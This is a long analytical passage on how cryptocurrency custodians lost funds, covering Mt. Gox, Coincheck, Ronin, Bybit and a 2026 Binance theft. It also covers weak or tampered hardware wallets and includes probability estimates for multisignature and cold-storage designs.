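Creditors got little help from the bankruptcy trustee, Nobuaki Kobayashi. He promised in his *Announcement of Commencement of Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2014) to investigate the missing coins "to the extent possible". At a creditors' meeting that July, he and the court often replied that the matter was confidential or still under investigation, according to CoinDesk's *Mt. Gox Creditors' Meeting Delivers Few Answers and One Apology*. Six years later, WizSec noted that the trustee had still not published or commented on any thefts.

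### Coincheck and the single online wallet

Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange, lost its coins in one night, when someone sent roughly 523 million NEM from one of its addresses at about 3 a.m. on 26 January 2018. Staff noticed the fall in the balance more than eight hours later, according to Fortune (2018). The coins were worth about 58 billion yen, or $534 million, and belonged to some 260,000 customers.

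The thieves apparently got in through emails containing malware, which Coincheck's chief operating officer said several employees had opened, according to SecurityWeek. Police found that the company's internal network had sent suspicious transmissions to servers in Europe and the United States about three days before the theft, according to a Japanese newspaper report cited by CoinGeek. Coincheck managed its encryption keys on that network. The network did not normally connect to outside servers, which may have made the keys seem safer than they were, but unlike a cold wallet, it still had a connection that malware could use.

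A later criminal case confirmed that the thief had obtained a private key. The defendant had received some of the stolen NEM. His lawyers argued that the original transfer was not computer fraud because the signature was valid, so the thief had given the network no false information. The Supreme Court of Japan (2024) upheld the conviction, holding that anyone who signs with a stolen key falsely presents himself as the key's legitimate holder. The ruling made it easier to punish people who handle stolen coins, but it could not reverse the transfer.

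Coincheck's president, Koichiro Wada, blamed technical difficulties and a shortage of staff for the company's not using a cold wallet. There is some truth in this, because prices had soared in late 2017 and exchanges had grown faster than they could hire. Inspectors found that the total assets of Japanese exchanges had grown by an average of 553% in a year, and that the firms held about 3.3 billion yen of customers' property for each employee, according to *仮想通貨交換業者に対するこれまでの対応等* (2018), a set of slides from Japan's Financial Services Agency. To keep NEM in cold storage, Coincheck would have needed a way to create keys offline and to sign with them when customers withdrew their coins. If it couldn't build this, it could have stopped accepting NEM deposits, but it let the holding grow to half a billion dollars in one hot wallet.

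Coincheck did not use multisignature either, Fortune (2018) reported. Multisignature would have stopped the thief only if Coincheck had kept the keys in separate places. If they had all been on the internal network, the same malware could have reached enough of them to sign a transfer.

Keeping most of the coins offline would have made a much bigger difference. If Coincheck had kept 5% of its NEM in the hot wallet, the same thief could have taken about 26 million coins, worth some 2.9 billion yen, which would still have been a serious theft. Custodians can't be sure of keeping intruders off their networks, so they should never keep an entire holding online.

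The Financial Services Agency demanded a report from Coincheck on the day of the theft, ordered it to improve its business on 29 January, inspected its offices on 2 February and issued a second improvement order on 8 March (Financial Services Agency, 2018). The January order required the company to establish the facts and causes of the theft, and to submit a plan by 13 February for preventing another. The March order was part of a wider crackdown on weak internal controls, in which the agency penalised seven exchanges and suspended the business of two of them (Bitcoin Magazine, 2018).

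The Financial Services Agency also asked every exchange to check its own systems and report back (*仮想通貨交換業者に対するシステムリスク管理態勢の自己点検について*, 2018). Coincheck was one of 16 firms that the law allowed to operate while the agency considered their applications to register. Japan had introduced registration after the collapse of Mt. Gox. By September 2018 the agency had rejected one of the 16 and 12 had dropped out. It was still reviewing improvement plans from the other three, including Coincheck. Japan's rule that exchanges keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency in cold storage came later.

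Coincheck paid its customers 88.549 yen in compensation for each coin, according to TechWave. The total was 46.3 billion yen, about a fifth less than the coins had been worth when they disappeared. The payout was lower because the company used an average price from the day and a half after it stopped trading in NEM.

### Ronin's nine keys

Ronin is the blockchain behind *Axie Infinity*, an online game from the company Sky Mavis. The Ronin bridge linked it to Ethereum. Players deposited ether or USDC, a coin that tracks the US dollar, and received matching tokens to use on Ronin. The writer Molly White compares such tokens to casino chips, which are worth little if the cashier runs out of money. The bridge held the coins that backed the tokens, so a theft from it could leave players with tokens they couldn't redeem.

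Nine computers called validators approved the bridge's deposits and withdrawals, and each one needed signatures from any five validators. Since players expected to withdraw at any time, the validators had to be online and sign without waiting for a person. In an exchange's terms, the bridge was a very large hot wallet.

Sky Mavis ran four of the validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a community organisation that supported the game. In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it provide free transactions, and Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission, according to *Back to Building*, Ronin's report on the theft.

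Sky Mavis staff were constantly receiving spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, and one employee fell for an attack. The attacker used that employee's access to enter the company's network and reach its four validators, then used the server for free transactions to obtain the Axie DAO validator's signature. On 23 March 2022 the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two withdrawals. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the ether was worth about $590 million when the company disclosed the theft. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers and valued it at $620 million.

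Sky Mavis discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The withdrawals had been visible on the public ledger, but the company had no proper system for tracking large payments from the bridge. A series of small thefts at Mt. Gox could pass for ordinary customer withdrawals, but Ronin lost more than half a billion dollars in two payments, which even a basic alarm on the bridge's balance would have caught. An alarm after the second payment could not have brought the money back, but it would have given the company six more days to ask exchanges to watch for the stolen funds.

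Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) states that the attacker hacked five private keys, but its own description suggests that he may have copied at most four. For the fifth signature, he needed only access to a server that the forgotten permission still allowed to request signatures from Axie DAO's validator. Changing Axie DAO's key would not have helped if the validator had used the new key to sign requests from the same server.

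Ronin's nine keys gave much less protection than their number suggests, because a thief could get the five signatures he needed by breaking into Sky Mavis alone. If he had an independent 5% chance of getting each key, his chance of getting at least five would be about 1 in 30,000, by the formula for m-of-n rules in the previous section. But if he had a 5% chance of breaking into Sky Mavis, he had a 5% chance of emptying the bridge, the same as for a wallet with a single key.

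Removing the old permission would have helped, but only up to a point. The thief would then have needed Sky Mavis and at least one of the five other validators. If each of those had a separate operator and the same 5% risk, his chance would have been

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 1.1%

That is less than a quarter of the original risk, but still more than 300 times the risk with nine independent keys. Most of the weakness came from letting one company run four validators when only five signatures were required.

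Sky Mavis had required five signatures because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck, and requiring more could have delayed withdrawals. After the theft it raised the requirement to eight. An intruder with Sky Mavis's four signatures and Axie DAO's would then have needed three more. But the bridge would stop processing withdrawals if two validators failed, whereas under the old rule it could continue with four down.

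The company called the small number of validators the root cause of the attack and planned to increase it to 21 within three months, and eventually to more than 100. It also redesigned the bridge so that a person had to approve very large withdrawals. The bridge reopened at the end of June 2022 with a daily limit and users' coins fully backed again, although Axie DAO was still missing 56,000 ether of its own, according to ForkLog.

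More validators make theft harder only if different organisations run them and none can sign for another. A custodian can test this by counting the organisations a thief would have to break into to collect enough signatures for a withdrawal. Before the Ronin theft, a thief had to break into only one organisation to withdraw the bridge's funds.

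## How was Bybit's cold wallet emptied when no key was stolen?

Thieves emptied Bybit's cold wallet on 21 February 2025 by altering a web page so that three executives, who thought they were approving a routine transfer, signed over control of the wallet. Unlike the thieves at Mt. Gox and Coincheck, they never obtained a key. They took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

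Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, held as much as $20 billion for its customers. Its Ethereum cold wallet was a smart contract that required at least three signatures. The contract and the website for using it came from Safe, which offers free multisignature software. Bybit's key holders reviewed each transaction on Safe's website and then signed it with a Ledger hardware wallet, a device that holds a private key and signs without releasing it.

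### From a developer's laptop to Bybit's screens

The attack began on 4 February on the laptop of a Safe developer, one of the few employees with extensive access to the company's cloud systems. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reported that, based on preliminary findings, Safe and the security company Mandiant think someone tricked the developer into running a program disguised as a stock-investment simulator. The program apparently communicated with a web address registered only two days earlier.

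Safe ran its website on Amazon's cloud service, where staff had to log in again every 12 hours with a second proof of identity. Each login produces a session token, a temporary credential that lets anyone who has a copy use the account until it expires. The attackers took the developer's tokens and entered Safe's cloud account on 5 February. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* reports that they also tried and failed to register their own login device. They therefore depended on the developer's active sessions and had to work the same hours as the developer. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* points out that this also helped them avoid notice.

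After about two weeks in the account, the attackers replaced part of the website's JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. A public web archive's copy of the site from 19 February contains the altered code. heise online dates the change to 17 February, but Elastic's chronology lists only suspicious traffic in the cloud account for that day.

Safe required several people to check each change to its product, so users asked how the new code had got through. The attackers most likely changed the published file in cloud storage without submitting anything for review. That would fit the Safe Ecosystem Foundation's statement that outside investigators had found no flaw in the website's source code.

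The altered code activated only for two wallet addresses, so Safe's website worked as before for nearly all users. One address was Bybit's cold wallet and the other probably belonged to the attackers, according to findings by the security firm Sygnia reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). If so, the attackers could have used their wallet to test the code before Bybit next used the site.

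### What the executives signed

On the evening of 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was at home in Singapore. He and two other executives had to approve a transfer of ether out of the cold wallet, he told the New York Times in an interview that the Oman Observer reprinted as *A $1.5 billion hack*. Zhou signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said afterwards that he had checked that the web address was Safe's, and that the page showed the correct destination.

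*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) gives the most detailed reconstruction of what happened in the browser. When an executive chose to sign, the altered code saved a copy of the real transaction, replaced it with a different one and sent the replacement to the hardware wallet. After the device returned a signature, the code restored the real transaction. The next executive therefore saw the transfer Bybit had intended, and the code made the same substitution again.

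Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the real transaction with a signature that did not match it. Safe later added a check that rejects such mismatches. The foundation's statement that investigators had found no vulnerability in Safe's services was therefore somewhat too favorable. The missing check may not have mattered much, though, because attackers who controlled the code on the page could also have changed what it displayed.

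The table compares an ordinary payment from the wallet with the transaction that the devices signed.

| Field | Ordinary payment of ether | Altered transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract written by the thieves |
| Amount | The ether to be moved | 0 |
| Operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegate call) |
| Data | Empty | An instruction named "transfer", with an address |

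The altered transaction changed the program that controlled the coins, but did not move any coins itself. Bybit's wallet consisted of two contracts. The first held the coins and stored the address of the second, which contained the rules for spending them, including the need for three signatures. Whenever someone used the wallet, the first contract ran the program at that address.

A delegate call makes a contract run another contract's code as its own, so that code can change the first contract's stored data. The thieves had put two contracts on Ethereum on 18 February, and the altered transaction made Bybit's wallet run one of them this way. The contract's "transfer" function had the same name as the one for an ordinary token payment, but it only overwrote the stored address with that of the thieves' other contract. From then on, the wallet ran the thieves' program, which had functions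 for sending out everything the wallet held.

Safe's contract lets anyone submit a transaction that has enough signatures, and the thieves submitted this one themselves. They then emptied the wallet in several more transactions. Two minutes after the takeover, they put clean files back on Safe's website. About half an hour after Zhou signed, Bybit's chief financial officer called to tell him the ether was gone.

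The thieves took 401,347 ether, worth $1.12 billion, according to The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025). They also took about $320 million in tokens that represent ether committed to helping run the network. The total was $1.44 billion, which most accounts round up to $1.5 billion.

The thieves replaced the wallet's program, which let them take everything with one approval that was much harder to read than a payment. If they had changed only the payment's destination and amount, a hardware wallet might have displayed a strange address beside an enormous sum, and the tokens would normally have needed separate approvals.

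Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed a group of North Korean hackers that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. It listed about 50 of the group's Ethereum addresses and asked exchanges to block transactions from them. The request had little effect. By September 2025, the thieves had turned all the proceeds into ordinary money, according to MSMT, a team from 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea. That is probably a slight exaggeration, since Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reported that investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million.

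Bybit did not have enough ether left to cover the loss, so it borrowed from other firms and used its own reserves. Bitget, a rival exchange, lent it 40,000 ether without interest or collateral. Zhou said Bybit processed every pending withdrawal within 12 hours.

### Why the hardware wallets did not protect the signers

A hardware wallet has its own screen so that its owner can check a transaction even when the computer beside it shows false details. This works only if the owner reads the screen and understands it. Blind signing means approving data that the device cannot show in a form a person can check. Zhou admitted that he had not checked the details on his Ledger before he signed.

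If he had looked, he might not have learned much. Some hardware wallets show only a fingerprint of the transaction, which is useless unless the owner has computed the correct one on another machine. Others follow a standard called EIP-712 and list the transaction's fields by name. Rivas and colleagues recreated the altered transaction on one of these devices, a Trezor Model T, and compared it with a normal one in a browser wallet. The two looked much alike, differing in long strings of letters and digits and in a few numbers that mean little to most people.

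EIP-712 does not solve the problem because it leaves the contents of the data field untranslated. A device can display the string in that field, but it can't show what the string will do without information about how the receiving contract will process it. At Bybit, the dangerous instruction was in that field.

The best clue was the operation number, which had changed from 0 to 1. Most of Bybit's transfers from the wallet were plain ether payments with a 0. But Bybit had made a legitimate delegate call on 14 January to move some tokens, so even a signer who knew that 1 meant a delegate call might have accepted it. Rivas and colleagues think a careful review of the data could have prevented the theft, and they are probably right. But a company can't rely on three busy executives to do this correctly every time.

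They also criticise Bybit's choice of contract. Safe's contract can carry out almost any instruction, so it suits many kinds of customer, but Bybit mostly needed to send coins from one wallet to another. A contract that could do only that would not have needed delegate calls, and the devices could have shown the amount and destination in plain words. Custom software has its own dangers, as the frozen Parity wallets showed, but a program with so few functions is easier to check.

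### How investigators traced the attack to Safe

On the day of the theft, most experts thought the thieves had infected the executives' own computers. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) gave this as the apparent cause. Taylor Moynahan, head of security at the wallet company MetaMask, told The Block that there was no sign of an intrusion at Safe, and Safe said one was highly unlikely. Since the thieves would have had to identify every signer and infect their computers without raising suspicion, some people wondered whether an insider had helped them.

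The experts had good reasons for their guess. Thieves had used infected computers in a similar attack four months earlier, and anyone who inspected Safe's website after the theft would have found nothing wrong because the Bybit thieves had already restored the original files.

However, browsers keep copies of the files they load, and the thieves had not erased those copies. Sygnia found the altered code on every computer the executives had used to start and sign the transaction. It traced the code to Safe's cloud storage and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Bybit published these interim findings, which The Block reported on 26 February. Bybit had an obvious interest in blaming its supplier, but Safe confirmed, against its own interest, that the attack had come through its developer's machine. A year later, BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) gave the same account.

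Investigators know less about how the attack started. The attackers deleted their malware and the command history from the developer's laptop, so investigators inferred the stock simulator's role from files left in a download folder and from similar attacks by the same group.

The theft needed three signatures from Bybit as well as the break-in at Safe, so Elastic's description of Safe as the sole point of failure fits only the break-in. Zhou's team had noticed three or four months earlier that Safe did not work properly with another of Bybit's security systems, according to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, but Bybit kept using Safe. "We should have switched to a better system," Zhou said afterwards, as quoted in heise online's *Biggest theft in history*. An executive at Ledger called such an arrangement unacceptable in 2025. Ledger is not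 a neutral critic, since it sells a competing product for companies and its devices signed the transaction that emptied the wallet, but Zhou's regrets support the criticism.

### Why more key holders would not have helped

All three executives used the same website, so the attackers deceived them all by altering one file. If Bybit had required ten signatures, the seven additional signers would have seen the same false page.

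In the earlier example of a 3-of-5 wallet with independent keys, the risk of theft was about 0.12%. Now suppose that the key holders share one signing interface, that a thief has a 2% chance of taking it over, and that he can then get every signature he needs. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. His total chance of success is the chance of taking over the interface, plus the chance of failing at that but getting three keys anyway:

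0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0211

or about 2.1%. The risk is 18 times as high as before, and the interface accounts for about 95% of it.

Requiring more signatures would now barely reduce the risk of theft. If the owner required all five, the risk would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while an accidental lockout would become far more likely. Making the interface safer would help much more. Halving the chance of a takeover to 1% would reduce the total risk to about 1.1%.

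The calculation assumes that no key holder ever notices the deception. If each of the three signers instead has an independent 50% chance of spotting a false transaction, and one objection stops the transfer, all three will miss it one time in eight. The risk from the interface then falls from 2% to 0.25%, or to about 0.06% with five required signers. Extra key holders therefore help if each can check the transaction without relying on the shared interface. At Bybit, the hardware wallets were supposed to provide that check.

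### Earlier thefts with the same pattern

Three large thefts in the nine months before the attack on Bybit had something in common with it, and the closest match was the theft of $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, in October 2024. An attacker posing as a former contractor sent a file over the messaging app Telegram, and malware from it infected several developers' computers. According to CertiK, Safe's website then appeared to show legitimate transactions while the developers' hardware wallets received malicious ones. The developers had simulated the transactions in advance and seen nothing unusual. By signing, they gave the attackers ownership of Radiant's lending contracts.

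In December 2024, more than two months before the Bybit theft, Radiant confirmed how its attackers had got in. Bybit also used Safe's website with hardware wallets, so it had a clear warning. It could still have wrongly concluded that clean laptops were enough. They might have saved Radiant, but they would not have protected Bybit, because its executives received the altered code from Safe's genuine website. Better checks on the hardware wallets could have stopped both attacks.

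WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million in July 2024, 45% of its users' assets, and ceased normal operations. Trail of Bits, writing on the day of the Bybit theft, blamed malware that changed what the signers saw on their computers. MSMT later reported that North Korean hackers broke into an outside provider. MSMT's account is probably the better guide to where the break-in happened, because Trail of Bits made the same assumption about Bybit and was wrong.

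The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoins, worth $308 million, in May 2024. The hackers first tricked an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software, into copying malicious code, according to SecurityWeek. About two months later, they used stolen session data to impersonate the employee on Ginco's internal communications system. American and Japanese authorities concluded that the hackers then "likely" altered a genuine transaction request from a DMM employee, according to The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024). As in the Bybit theft, the hackers attacked a supplier and seem to have misused a genuine request, but the authorities did not mention a false screen, and nobody has shown that the DMM theft involved blind signing.

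MSMT attributes all these thefts to North Korea. Protos' *CHART* questions whether MSMT has identified every theft on its list correctly, but the FBI and Japanese police also blamed TraderTraitor for the DMM theft.

The security company Check Point says it also gave a warning. In July 2024, it described how attackers were misusing execTransaction, a function in Safe's contracts, and *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) presents the Bybit theft as the next step in the same development. This warning was less useful than Radiant's experience because a Safe wallet uses execTransaction to carry out every approved transaction, legitimate or not, so Bybit could not have switched it off.

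### Was this a failure of cold storage?

Many people in the industry had considered cold wallets and multisignature among the safest ways to hold coins, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*. Barda and colleagues correctly concluded from the theft that a cold wallet is not automatically safe if an attacker can change what its signers see, but this doesn't mean that keeping the keys offline was useless.

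The keys stayed secret, which limited what the thieves could do. The Mt. Gox thief had copied the keys and could take coins for almost two years without anyone's approval. The Bybit thieves had to wait until the executives wanted to make a transfer, and could change only what the executives signed. They emptied one wallet, which held about 7% of the $20 billion in Bybit's care. Soon afterwards, Bybit moved about $3 billion of its other holdings, and Zhou assured the public that this was not another hack.

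Bybit's procedure was also a weak form of cold storage. The keys were on separate devices, but the executives prepared and reviewed the transaction through a public website on internet-connected computers, and at least one of them was at home. A hardware wallet stops a thief from copying the key, but an owner who signs through an online laptop depends on that laptop unless the device can clearly show what it is signing. The founder of the security company Phylax, who goes by Odysseus, was right about this dependence but exaggerated when he argued that it makes a hardware wallet pointless.

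A locked room of the kind Takei and Shudo describe might not have stopped the theft. An online computer would still have prepared the transaction, and if it had loaded Safe's altered page, it could have printed the thieves' transaction as a QR code beside the details of the intended transfer. The key holders would then have carried the thieves' transaction into the room. The offline computer would have protected them only if its own software could decode the transaction and show that it moved no ether and ran an unknown contract. A Ledger without such software has the same weakness, even if its key is secure.

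Bybit's executives decided to move some ether to another Bybit wallet, but their devices signed a transaction that changed who controlled the cold wallet. The wallet carried out the change as soon as it had three valid signatures. Separate checks on each transaction, or a timelock that delayed changes to the wallet's program, could have exposed the mismatch before the coins left. The same mismatch can occur at any offline store, including a vault for model checkpoints, if people approve releases on a screen that an intruder can alter.

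## What if the signing service or the offline device is itself compromised?

The Bybit thieves had to deceive three people, but a hot wallet's signing service automatically signs the transactions that other systems send it, without a person's approval. On 29 October 2026, hackers used Binance's signing service to take about $6.3 billion, more than four times the Bybit loss. Offline devices have different weaknesses. In July and August 2026, it emerged that outsiders could recover keys made by the Coldcard, an offline device for holding bitcoin. Some resold Ledger hardware wallets contained an added chip that sent out their owners' secrets.

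### From a job interview to the signing service

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the account of the attack that Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team detected it and replaced the engineer's device, but the hackers had already learned important details about the engineer and other developers. Those details probably helped them decide whom to approach next, although nobody has shown this.

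Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break in during 2026. That is a good record, but it may not be enough against attackers who keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 58 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁸ ≈ 44%

so an exchange has to expect that an intruder will sometimes control an employee's computer.

The successful attempt had begun by September, when someone contacted a software engineer about a fake job. During the second interview, the engineer was told to download an assignment containing malicious code. Binance's security software missed it, and the hackers removed the traces of their entry. They could then replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. From 20 October they used the engineer's device to take over two others.

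Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. Engineers often let AI tools read their files and run commands, so a tampered tool would have been a good way for the hackers to move from one computer to the next. But Greig does not describe this step in detail, and the tool's exact role is unclear.

The hackers reached Binance's wallet tools by 29 October, using credentials stolen from employees. In its *Security Incident Update*, posted the next day, Binance said it suspected that the last step went through the laptop of a DevOps engineer, one of the people who install and run a company's software. The hackers apparently used this laptop to enter a service container, an isolated environment in which a program runs, and submitted withdrawals from there.

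The first transactions moved almost $400 million. Binance noticed and began to investigate, but then $1.4 billion in bitcoin left. The analysis firm TRM Labs put the total at $6.36 billion and found that most of it moved in about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). That is an average of at least $159 million a minute, too fast for people to investigate one transfer before the next. Binance also admitted that it lost valuable time because it had to devise a procedure during the theft for revoking the hackers' access.

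Before the Binance theft, Bitget, the rival that had lent Bybit 40,000 ether, lost $387 million "the same way" in September 2026, according to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026). Donnelly attributes both thefts to North Korea. The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, the group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft, and North Korea denied any part in it.

### How one signature handed over a wallet

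About half of the money left Binance through a fairly new feature of Ethereum. Until May 2025, as Donnelly explains, each signature from a simple Ethereum wallet authorised one payment. That month, Ethereum's developers introduced EIP-7702, which lets the owner of such a wallet sign a delegation to a smart contract. The wallet then runs the contract's program as its own. A delegation is like a power of attorney, in that it lets somebody else act for the owner until the owner cancels it.

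*How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the public ledger. The attacker used an address funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. He used it to put a contract on Ethereum called a "sweeper", which sends out everything a wallet holds, and tried the contract on three test wallets.

The attacker also obtained 50 delegations to the sweeper, all signed with the key of Binance 14, one of the exchange's main hot wallets. He needed only one to work, but each delegation contains a number that must match the wallet's current transaction count. For example, if the count is 1,000 when he starts collecting signatures and the wallet makes 12 payments before the network processes his request, only a delegation with the number 1,012 will work. Binance 14 had made almost 19 million outgoing transactions and was constantly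 in use, so the attacker prepared a range of numbers. He sent all 50 in a single transaction at 20:20:59 UTC, and exactly one took effect.

Three and a half minutes later, the attacker called the sweeper, which sent him 167,464 ether and 1.62 billion USDT, a coin that tracks the US dollar. A second function in the sweeper took 823 million USDC through a contract connected to another wallet, Binance 34. That contract apparently accepted instructions from Binance 14. If so, the delegation gave the attacker Binance 14's permissions elsewhere as well as its coins, much as the forgotten permission at Ronin had given the thief there an extra signature.

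Binance suspended withdrawals, which stopped its own systems from sending payments but could not cancel the delegation. The delegation was already on the Ethereum ledger, and thousands of computers outside Binance's control would carry it out whenever the attacker called the sweeper. The attacker no longer needed Binance's signing service, credentials or network. To stop him, Binance had to use the wallet's key again to sign a cancellation, which took effect at 00:10:35, almost three hours and 50 minutes after the delegation.

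Until then, any coins that arrived at Binance 14 were at risk. A routine refill from cold storage could have given the attacker the offline reserves too, as probably happened at Mt. Gox. There is no sign that Binance's staff made this mistake.

Tomlin regards the delegation as mainly a convenience, because the attacker could already get Binance's keys to sign anything. The ledger supports this view, because it shows that another hot wallet, Binance 16, lost 28,005.6 ether and eight kinds of token through ordinary transfers 24 seconds after the sweeper's first payment. The attacker also used ordinary transfers on Base, Arbitrum, Polygon and several other networks.

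The first withdrawal from Binance 14 was worth about $2.5 billion, according to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of an early report by the security company Blockaid. Together with the 823 million USDC, that makes about $3.3 billion taken through the delegation. The attacker took roughly $3 billion more without it. A ban on delegations would therefore not have prevented an enormous theft, but it would have made the attack easier to end, because the attacker would have lost control of the wallet as soon as Binance cut off his access to the signing service.

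### Stolen keys or a misused service?

Blockaid first thought the attacker had a copy of Binance 14's private key. Its automated system raised an alarm within two minutes of the first withdrawal and treated a leaked key as confirmed within 11 minutes. Binance said the next day that it had found no evidence of a leak. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* also pointed to a compromise of the systems that sign for the hot wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* was more careful than Blockaid and said only that a delegation needs a valid signature from the account and that it was still unclear who had been able to produce one.

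The ledger cannot show whether the attacker stole a key or got Binance's service to sign, because the signatures would look the same. Even the 50 delegations fit both explanations, since a thief with a copied key would also have had to match the transaction count of a busy wallet.

The number of wallets is slightly better evidence. Blockaid found that ten other Binance hot wallets, on four blockchains, sent coins to the same address within 12 minutes of the first withdrawal. Access to one service that signs for many wallets would easily explain this. A thief with copied keys would have needed many of them, although they might all have been stored in one place.

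Binance's explanation is probably right, because its investigators could examine the company's internal records, while Blockaid could see only the ledger and had only a few minutes to study it. But nearly everything known about how the attack got from the fake interview to the signing service comes from Binance, which has an interest in how the incident reflects on it. The company has hired an outside security firm to check its findings.

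If a thief has copied a key, the exchange has to move everything to new keys. If he has only misused the signing service, the exchange can stop him by shutting him out, unless he has already obtained something lasting, such as a delegation. Binance replaced both the wallets and the stolen credentials, which made sense in either case.

A hardware security module would have helped only against copying of the keys. Binance's arrangement was safe only if every request that reached the signer was legitimate, and the hackers sent it illegitimate ones without breaking any cryptography.

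### What cold storage did at Binance

Binance says that the attack hit its hot wallets and that most of its customers' assets were offline. The stolen $6.34 billion was a little under 4% of the exchange's assets, which is consistent with this. Bybit had lost a larger share, about 7%, from a cold wallet.

The hackers had also been inside Binance's systems for at least nine days, and probably for more than a month. If the same signing service could have reached the keys to the other 96%, the hackers would have had every reason to use them. This makes Binance a fairly good example of cold storage limiting a loss, even though the loss was the largest on record.

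But outsiders cannot confirm it, because the ledger does not show where the keys are. Some of what remained may have been in hot wallets that the hackers missed or had no time to empty. Binance promised to publish an updated proof of reserves, a demonstration that it holds enough coins to cover what it owes, but that would not confirm it either.

### Offline keys that an outsider can guess

The Coldcard can sign transactions without connecting to a computer. The flaw revealed in 2026 shows that working offline is not enough protection if outsiders can recover the keys the device makes.

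A private key is safe because there are too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. Its strength is usually measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A hardware wallet normally starts from a random number of 128 or 256 bits. If the device generates this number badly, it is still just as long, but an attacker has to search only the values the device could have produced. The table shows how long a search would take at an illustrative speed of one million guesses per second.

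| Bits that are really random | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 48 | 280 trillion | 9 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

An attacker with 1,000 such computers could finish the 48-bit search in a little over three days. The 128-bit search would remain hopeless.

The public ledger makes the search more rewarding. For each possible key, the attacker calculates the address and checks the ledger to see whether it holds any coins. He doesn't have to pick a victim first, because one search covers everyone whose wallet has the same fault.

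In 2023, researchers found a flaw, which they named Milk Sad, in Libbitcoin Explorer, a program that some people used to create bitcoin keys. The program started its random number generator from only 32 bits of the computer's clock. The generator stretched this value into a long number that looked random, but thieves worked through the possible starting values and emptied the wallets. Keeping the computer in a locked room would not have protected the keys, because thieves could guess them without access to it.

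Owners are unlikely to notice a weak key by using it, because a guessable key still signs correctly and would pass the trial withdrawal that Takei and Shudo describe. Statistical tests of the key's digits would not help much either, since a generator can produce random-looking digits from a guessable starting value. Somebody has to examine how the device obtains its randomness. New software cannot repair an old key, so owners also have to create new keys and move their coins before a thief takes them.

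Owners can reduce the danger by adding their own randomness. Each roll of a fair die adds about 2.6 bits, so 50 rolls add about 129 bits, which is enough even if the device adds none. This works only if the device uses the rolls correctly.

Multisignature helps if the keys come from different kinds of device. Suppose that each model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that lets outsiders recover its keys. If a 3-of-5 wallet uses the same model for all five keys, one flaw exposes all of them, and the risk is 1%. Now suppose that the owner makes two keys on one model, two on a second and one on a third. A thief needs flaws in at least two of the three models, and the chance of that is

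3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The risk is more than 30 times lower with the same number of keys and signatures. But the device models would have to be truly different, because devices from two manufacturers that use the same faulty software would have the same flaw.

### Devices altered before they reach the owner

Someone had opened the tampered Ledger devices before resale and added a chip that sent out their secrets over a cellular link. Even if a buyer kept such a device away from every computer, the key would still be on a machine with its own connection to the outside world.

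This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker alters a product before it reaches the user. Hardware wallets are attractive targets because buyers trust them with their cryptocurrency and rarely open them. During setup, a device usually displays its recovery phrase, a list of words from which the owner can rebuild the keys. An attacker who added a chip that could read what the device sent to its screen would get the phrase without breaking into the security chip that stores the keys. Software that checks whether the security chip is genuine might find nothing wrong, because that chip could be the original.

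An attacker who chooses the keys himself doesn't need a radio. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky took apart a counterfeit Trezor, another brand of hardware wallet, after its owner lost 1.33 bitcoins. Its altered software replaced the random recovery phrase with one of 20 that the attackers had prepared. The attackers already had the key when the victim opened the box, so the device never had to send them anything. A room that blocked every signal would have stopped the chip in the tampered Ledgers but would not have prevented this theft.

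The metal detector at the door of a custodian's signing room would not help against a compromised device that staff bring in on purpose. The stripped-down computer in Takei and Shudo's design offers some protection, because staff who have taken a computer apart are more likely to notice an extra component than staff who receive a sealed device. They still have to trust the chips they leave inside.

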